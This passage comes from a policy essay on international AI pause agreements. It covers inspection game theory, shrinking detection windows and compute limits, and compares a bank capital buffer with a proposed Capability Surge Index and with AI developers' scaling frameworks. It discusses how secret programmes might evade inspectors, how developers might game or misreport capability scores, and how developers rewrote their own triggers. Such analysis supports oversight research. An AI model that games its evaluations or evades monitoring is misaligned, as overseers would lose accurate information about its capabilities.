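Setting this to zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

With Gan's values, a = 0.001616 and δ = 0.1063, so δG/a is about 3.85 and

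T = ln(4.85) / 0.1063 ≈ 14.9 months

At first, diffusion closes almost four times as much of the gap each month as the follower's own research does. But as the follower gets closer, it has less to learn from the leader, and once about three-quarters of the gap has closed, its own research contributes more than diffusion does. This is why a follower six months behind needs over a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

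Gan's full model gives 12 months instead of 14.9 because the follower's research speeds up. Compute doubles every six months, and Gan assumes that research speed rises with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. Better models also make research a little more productive. By month 12, the follower's own research is more than twice as fast as at the start.

Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time and chose a and δ to produce it. The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which guesses that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. That estimated lead is close to the measured lag of open-weight models, but nobody has measured the catch-up time because no leader has ever stopped development.

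### Why the window shrinks

Suppose both countries pause but keep building data centers. If the follower secretly restarts after a year, the gap is the same as before, but the follower has four times the compute and does research twice as fast. Doubling *a* in the simple formula cuts the catch-up time from 14.9 months to 10.1. The full model has the same pattern.

| Month of secret restart | Catch-up time, simple formula | Catch-up time, full model |
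|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.9 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 12.4 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 10.1 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough on the first day of the pause but too slow a year later, so a treaty with a fixed inspection standard would become weaker even if no one broke it.

### What the inspections must achieve

Gan next asks whether both governments would pay for inspections good enough to deter cheating. The model gives each country a score for every outcome: 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a country in time, its rival restarts and both are back in the race. With a probability p of being caught in time, cheating is therefore worth

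1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This equals the 2.5 from cooperating when p is about 32%. Any lower chance of being caught makes cheating the better bet.

Inspectors find a secret programme at random, at a rate that depends on how much the governments spend. To have a 32% chance of finding it within 12 months, they need an average search time of 31 months. By month 24 of the pause, the window for finding it has shrunk, and they need an average of 15 months. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, which at Gan's assumed prices pays for an average of 18 months at best. Inspections of that quality deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.89 months, which lasts until 18.9 months into the pause. After that, both governments would rather race than pay for the faster inspections they would need.

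| Case | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which gives each country less reason to cheat and makes inspections more valuable. In the half-cost case, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8 because too little of Gan's 36-month pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

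A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months even without diffusion. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the main example's prices. At half the price, an agreement could at least begin. Chip controls that slow China's growth in compute could therefore make a later pause easier to enforce, although Chinese leaders may be less willing to sign an agreement that locks in their disadvantage.

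A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard for national security, because about two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed. If governments required a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time, inspections would cost slightly more than cooperation is worth in the main example, even on the first day.

### Which results depend on the assumptions

The most robust result is that the time left to respond shrinks. This holds whenever compute keeps growing, the leader's capability stays frozen and more compute speeds up research. The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. Gan says no evidence guides the values the model places on survival and strategic control, and the cost of inspections is equally hypothetical.

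The scores also assume that a race is much less dangerous than Plan A's planners fear. In the game, a race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time and a pause 10% of the time. Simulating the planners' scenario gives 80% for a race and 2.3% for a 36-month pause. With those risks, a leader that discovered cheating would at first prefer to keep waiting, because restarting the race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this, so no amount of inspection would deter it from cheating. The threat to restart the race becomes believable only after safety research has made racing less deadly, and cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The 18.9-month figure depends on the game's original risks, so it should be quoted with this result.

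Slower compute growth, however, would lengthen the window. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, quotes the plan's forecast for 2034 to 2040, which implies that compute would double only about every 18 months. That is a third of Gan's growth rate, so the window would take roughly three times as long to shrink. By a rough calculation, cooperation could then last over four years, most of Plan A's five-year pause.

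But Plan A would also bring the two countries closer in AI capability. According to Davidson, the US share of the world's compute would fall from about 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from about 8% to 20%. Published research would also help China catch up in methods. If the two countries were equal in capability, any secret progress would put the cheat ahead, so whether cooperation lasts depends on how large a lead is decisive. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, but it cannot begin if six months is enough.

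Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. If only reaching the top first matters, the follower has little reason to cheat.

The price of inspections in the model covers only money and effort, not security risks. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness it needs can endanger a country. Inspectors who learn how a data center works may also learn how to sabotage it. If this risk had the same effect as raising the price of inspections by about 75%, the agreement in the main example could not start. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, so it leaves out the harm from restarting a race by mistake.

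### Limiting compute instead

If growing compute shortens the window, a treaty could limit compute as well as training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. It would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site.

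Sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would need about five years to do 10^24 operations. But if training methods improved sixfold in a year, the same chips could then match that result in ten months. To keep the same capability out of reach, the parties would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 1.7 × 10^23 after one year and 2.8 × 10^22 after two.

The draft lets the parties change the limits after the treaty takes effect. Only a few governments would need to agree to a change, starting with an executive council of the US and China, so they could lower the limits fairly quickly. Its ban on research into better methods would make large cuts less necessary. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

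Davidson suggests a middle course, in which governments ban new data centers and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. This would stop the growth in compute that drives Gan's clock. It would also be easier to reverse than letting compute grow, because governments can lift a freeze later but would have to destroy enormously valuable equipment to undo growth. The main drawbacks are that better software can leak to secret projects, and that large models with readable reasoning may be safer than small, efficient ones without it.

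### Objections on verification

The tools for verifying a pause are not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that, with serious effort, governments could verify compliance with data center rules within a few years, using special monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had checked. Plan A allows one to two years.

The AI Futures Project proposes building verification tools before any agreement is signed. Without preparation, it says, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time because it could not prove what the chips were doing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. IFP notes that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to slow automated AI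 research through international coordination. This preparation could shorten policy latency by years, and much of it would be useful even if the talks failed.

Hidden chips may be a smaller problem than they seem. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal. If inspectors controlled the chip factories, the project could not easily get more. Gan's shrinking window is therefore mainly a problem with declared data centers, whose compute keeps growing, so inspectors need to be especially good at telling what their chips are doing.

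Davidson's most serious worry is that the time to respond could be far shorter than Gan's window. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. Davidson calculates that compute would grow about 10,000-fold by 2040, so a burst that would once have taken a year could take less than a day. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate engineering, while Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top experts, where a secret restart could be much more dangerous. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, replies that the danger depends heavily on how well people can control AI when the burst begins, and that knowledge of how to control it should improve during the pause. That knowledge could make a restart safer, but it would not give the other country more time to respond.

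### Objections on enforcement and politics

Because the time to respond could be so short, Plan A relies on the threat of destroying the new data centers. American ones would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within reach of the United States. If one country broke the deal, the other would destroy that country's data centers.

Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. It would lose its own data centers in return, while the country that cheated might already have copied its best model elsewhere. As a possible fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the strikes without human approval. That would remove the delay, but a false alarm could start a war before anyone checked it. Plan A's chip rules include a milder response. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*,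 software on the chips would eventually let either country halt the chips' work at any time. Officials could undo a mistaken halt within hours, so they could act on weaker evidence, although a country planning to cheat would try to disable the software first.

The two countries could also disagree about what the deal forbids. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan only makes each country's training practices visible. A practice is then banned if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. Careful drafting may not prevent disputes, since it didn't stop governments from arguing about who could trigger the sanctions on Iran. Kokotajlo expects something closer to the wartime alliance between Washington and Moscow, with hundreds of officials in constant contact. That contact could settle many misunderstandings, but it would help least when relations were already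 breaking down.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and others would bargain over security guarantees and access to technology, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of sovereign states. According to Astral Codex Ten, the US and China have enough influence over the chip-making countries to secure their cooperation. Friedman's point seems stronger for the countries that would have to host another power's bombing targets.

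Even the planners put the chance of something like Plan A at only 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. The US could start this without a treaty, but in Gan's main example it could pause for only 12 months before China overtook it.

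## Automatic triggers in banking and in AI developers' frameworks

Under a pause like Plan A, a government has to notice a breach and then decide how to respond. An automatic trigger removes the second step, at least in principle, because people choose the response beforehand.

A trigger consists of an indicator, a level, a response fixed in advance and, usually, someone who can override it. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close during most of the trading day, so nobody has to judge at the time whether the fall is serious. In the Iran snapback, the Security Council could override the trigger by voting to keep the sanctions lifted.

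Bank regulators have used a more elaborate trigger for over a decade, long enough for researchers to study how often they follow it.

### The countercyclical capital buffer

A bank's capital, the money from its shareholders and past profits, absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Excessive lending often precedes a banking crisis, so after the crisis of 2007–08 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, designed a requirement that banks add capital during a credit boom. Banks can use this added capital when the boom ends.

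The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) sets out the calculation. A regulator adds up the debts of households and non-financial companies, divides the total by GDP, and compares this ratio with its long-term trend. If debts are 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points.

The suggested buffer is zero for a gap of up to 2 points and reaches its usual maximum, 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, at 10 points. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more.) Between those levels it rises in a straight line:

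buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 gives 2.5 × 4 / 8, or 1.25%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need an extra €1.25 billion of capital.

The committee chose this gap after comparing it with other indicators. Property prices tend to return to trend well before banks get into trouble, so a rule based on them would have released the buffer too early. Low loan losses were a poor warning sign because losses are about equally low in mild and dangerous booms.

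Regulators announce increases in required capital up to 12 months ahead but make cuts immediately. A bank that suddenly needs a higher ratio of capital to loans can meet the requirement by lending less, which hurts its customers. Given a year, it can retain profits or sell shares instead. In a crisis, banks may stop lending to protect their ratios, and a cut that took effect a year later would come too late to help.

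Foreign banks lending in the country generally have to meet the same requirement, up to 2.5%, so domestic banks don't lose business to competitors with looser rules.

### March 2020 and the role of judgment

Regulators first made widespread use of the buffer in a downturn during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Bank of England cut its buffer rate from 1% to 0% with immediate effect, cancelling a planned rise to 2% by December 2020. It expected to keep the rate at 0% for at least a year, so, given the notice period, no increase would take effect before March 2022. *Countercyclical buffer releases may free €6bn at top EU banks* lists eight EU countries, plus Norway and the UK, that cut their rates to zero or close to it within weeks.

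Regulators cut the countercyclical buffer quickly, but many had little to cut. The European Central Bank's *Macroprudential capital buffers* notes that the rate was still 0% in many euro area countries when the pandemic began. Germany had announced a rate of 0.25% in 2019 but withdrew it in March 2020, before it took effect. The Basel Committee (2022) later found evidence that temporary cuts in capital requirements had supported lending, though those cuts were not limited to the countercyclical buffer.

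Regulators made the 2020 cuts on their own judgment, and strictly following a formula might have raised the buffer instead. Suppose debts are 150% of GDP, on trend, and GDP then falls by 5%. The ratio rises to about 158% although nobody has borrowed more. If the trend barely moves, the gap is almost 8 points, and the formula gives a buffer of about 1.8% during a recession. The committee's guidance warns about this case.

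Regulators depart from the formula in ordinary times too. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) reviewed 33 countries, 15 of which had announced a positive rate by the end of 2019. The rates matched the formula in relatively few cases. Seven countries, including the UK and Ireland, had set a positive rate while the gap was far below zero. One reason is that a long boom pulls up the trend, so the measured gap can stay negative for years afterwards. Six others, including Germany and Sweden, had at times set a lower rate than the formula gave.

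Researchers disagree about what regulators use instead. *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?* (Herz and Keller, 2023) found that regulators respond to house prices and bad loans. *From Official Guidelines to Practice* (Döme and Sigmund, 2025) studied European decisions from 2015 to 2023 and found that the recommended indicators explained little. A country's decision to keep some buffer in place even in normal times mattered more. The samples differed, since Herz and Keller included only countries that had already activated the buffer, but neither study found that the credit gap drove decisions.

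Ignoring the formula may leave banks with too little capital in a crisis. Döme and Sigmund estimate that if European regulators had followed it before 2008, banks would have had almost €290 billion of extra capital by 2006. EU governments later spent about €240 billion supporting financial institutions. Comparing the two figures overstates the formula's value, because the committee chose the formula's levels in 2010 using data that included the crisis, and spare capital at a sound bank in one country would not have rescued a failing bank in another.

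Under the current guideline, the Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), regulators must publish the gap and explain their decisions, but the gap need not be the main factor. In practice, the formula serves as a warning, and regulators must give reasons for how they respond. According to the Basel Committee (2024), a growing number of countries also rely less on this warning by requiring a positive buffer even when risks look normal. They can then release the buffer in any emergency, including one that the credit data did not predict.

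### The Capability Surge Index

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a similar system for the AI models that developers use internally. Controls would tighten when capabilities across the industry were rising unusually fast. The main indicator, the Capability Surge Index, builds on a score for each model:

score = C × A × R

C is the model's effective training compute. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level seen in the industry so far. The index measures how fast the total score of the most important developers has been rising. Officials would also watch two faster signals: whether models pass dangerous-capability tests that officials had named in advance, and how fast AI agents improve on standard tests.

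Mehta gives the example of a hypothetical research agent with 3 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Multiplying the three gives a score of 3.15 × 10^25, below the illustrative top tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these higher values, which raise the score to about 6.4 × 10^25, so the developer's incomplete disclosure puts the agent in the top tier.

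Testers in the example have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but Mehta gives less weight to hours from testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The weighted total is 588 hours, below the required 1,000. The model also behaves too inconsistently on long tasks. In response, the developer must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from writing to the software pipeline, give it no new users or tools, and pay for an independent evaluation.

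Mehta expects developers to game these numbers, as banks did when they used their own models to calculate how risky their assets were. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own figure for risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. The AI version would have standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, outside audits, and penalties for false reports. Averaging over recent weeks or months also reduces what a developer can gain by holding back one result or timing one release.

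### Whether the index would measure the right thing

The credit gap is an imperfect indicator, but there is good data on it. Döme and Sigmund used figures for more than 40 countries, covering over 45 years on average, and the Basel Committee could check its thresholds against many past crises. AI has had no comparable series of catastrophes, so nobody can say what value of the index should cause alarm, and Mehta does not propose one.

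The score also has a weakness, because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leaders. If every leading developer's agents became twice as autonomous in one quarter, their autonomy scores could stay the same, and the main index would reflect only the growth in compute. The faster signals might detect the change if the tests were still hard enough for the models.

Mehta concedes that AI has no equivalent of audited accounts and that the measures are estimates built on other estimates, which could give false assurance. Mehta therefore proposes starting with a voluntary pilot and running exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, to see whether the system speeds up the response. This is a sensible way to test the reporting, but it cannot establish which level of the index is dangerous.

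The timetable would also need to differ from banking's. Banking's 12-month notice period is about twice the recent diffusion lag, so AI controls would have to tighten at once and loosen slowly. Mehta wants them to loosen when progress slows, partly because rules that do so are more likely to survive a change of government. This makes sense for controls on the pace of development, but not for controls on a dangerous ability, which does not go away when progress slows.

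#### The cost of errors

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of missing a real danger, and p the probability that an alarm is real. Responding is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should respond to any warning with more than a 5% chance of being real.

Real dangers are probably rare, so even a good alarm would often be wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 reviews coincide with a real danger, and the alarm sounds in 4 of those 5 and in 10 of the other 95. Only 4 of its 14 warnings would be real. Responding to every warning is still worthwhile if a missed danger does more than two and a half times as much harm as a false alarm, but officials may start to ignore the alarm after several false ones.

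False alarms are easier to tolerate when the response is milder. In Mehta's example, a mistake would inconvenience about 400 researchers for a while. Cutting off every customer, as the June 2026 licence order did, is hard to justify with a signal that is wrong most of the time.

### If-then commitments

AI developers already have their own triggers. Holden Karnofsky described them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to stop users from getting that help and thieves from stealing the model's weights. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive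 can still agree on what should happen if it does.

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have since published similar frameworks.

The best-known activation came on May 22, 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. The trigger was the ability to substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It activated the safeguards because it could not do the same for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability. The company added classifiers to block help with such weapons, along with more than 100 security measures, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

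A developer that adds safeguards when it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, instead of waiting until the model "has crossed" it, will have more false alarms but miss fewer dangers. That was a reasonable choice here because the safeguards were narrow and blocked questions most customers would never ask. They were also in place on the day of release, which no government rule in this field has achieved.

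#### Clauses about rivals

The frameworks also let developers relax their commitments in response to what competitors do. Anthropic's October 2024 policy said the company might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

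The reasoning is that one developer's restraint prevents little harm if the same ability is available elsewhere. But these clauses let the least careful developer influence the others' safeguards, and open weights make that more likely. If the clauses applied to hacking in the same way, a developer could cite a weakly safeguarded open model such as GLM-5.3 as grounds to relax its own safeguards. Such a commitment may therefore bind for little longer than the diffusion lag. Bank regulators avoid this problem by applying the buffer to foreign competitors, but no developer can impose its policy on a rival.

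### When the developer can rewrite the trigger

A bank cannot change the capital rules, but an AI developer writes its own framework, tests its own models, decides whether they have crossed a threshold, and can change the framework at any time.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic therefore kept its promise to meet the standard partly by changing what the standard required, though the change may have been realistic, since such employees are very hard to stop.

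Developers have revised the indicators too. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks and said it would handle that risk through other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Each decision is defensible, but a model that became dangerously persuasive would now set off a trigger at Google DeepMind and not at OpenAI.

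The largest revision was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. According to Mehta, it replaced earlier commitments to pause or halt with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. *TIME* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company issued four more versions by July 8, ending with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Its August risk report lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so checking whether a model has crossed a threshold requires first checking which version applied.

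According to MarketNews's summary of the company's announcement, Anthropic rewrote its policy because the capability thresholds had turned out less clear than expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements at the highest levels. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The post also rejects the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing regardless of what its competitors did.

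GovAI accepts much of this and argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. It also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A pause that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure offered little protection, but outsiders could at least have held the company to the earlier promise.

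The new roadmap is easier to meet but harder to use as a trigger. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal system that matches outside testers at finding ways around the company's weapons safeguards. Anthropic reported success in October, almost three months early. The work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and the roadmap entry does not say that the company would have held back a model if it had missed the date.

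Anthropic still acts on its safety policy. In November 2026, shortly before a planned stock market listing, it activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing"), which summarises a *Financial Times* report. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The pause is some evidence of sincerity, because the company stands to lose revenue by waiting. But the company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, and a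 pause on release does not stop a developer from training stronger models or using them itself.

Outside checks on changes to developers' frameworks are still weak. Anthropic says that since April, a group of trustees with some power over its board has been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports, and the reviewers have needed the group's approval. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Neither measure prevents a developer from weakening a threshold just before a model crosses it.

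Legislators could apply the buffer's notice period in reverse, letting developers strengthen a safeguard immediately but weaken one only after, say, six months' public notice. Under that rule, Anthropic's change of May 14, 2025, could not have applied to Opus 4 at its release. But a developer that found a safeguard was badly designed would have to keep it for another six months, unless an independent body could approve an earlier change.
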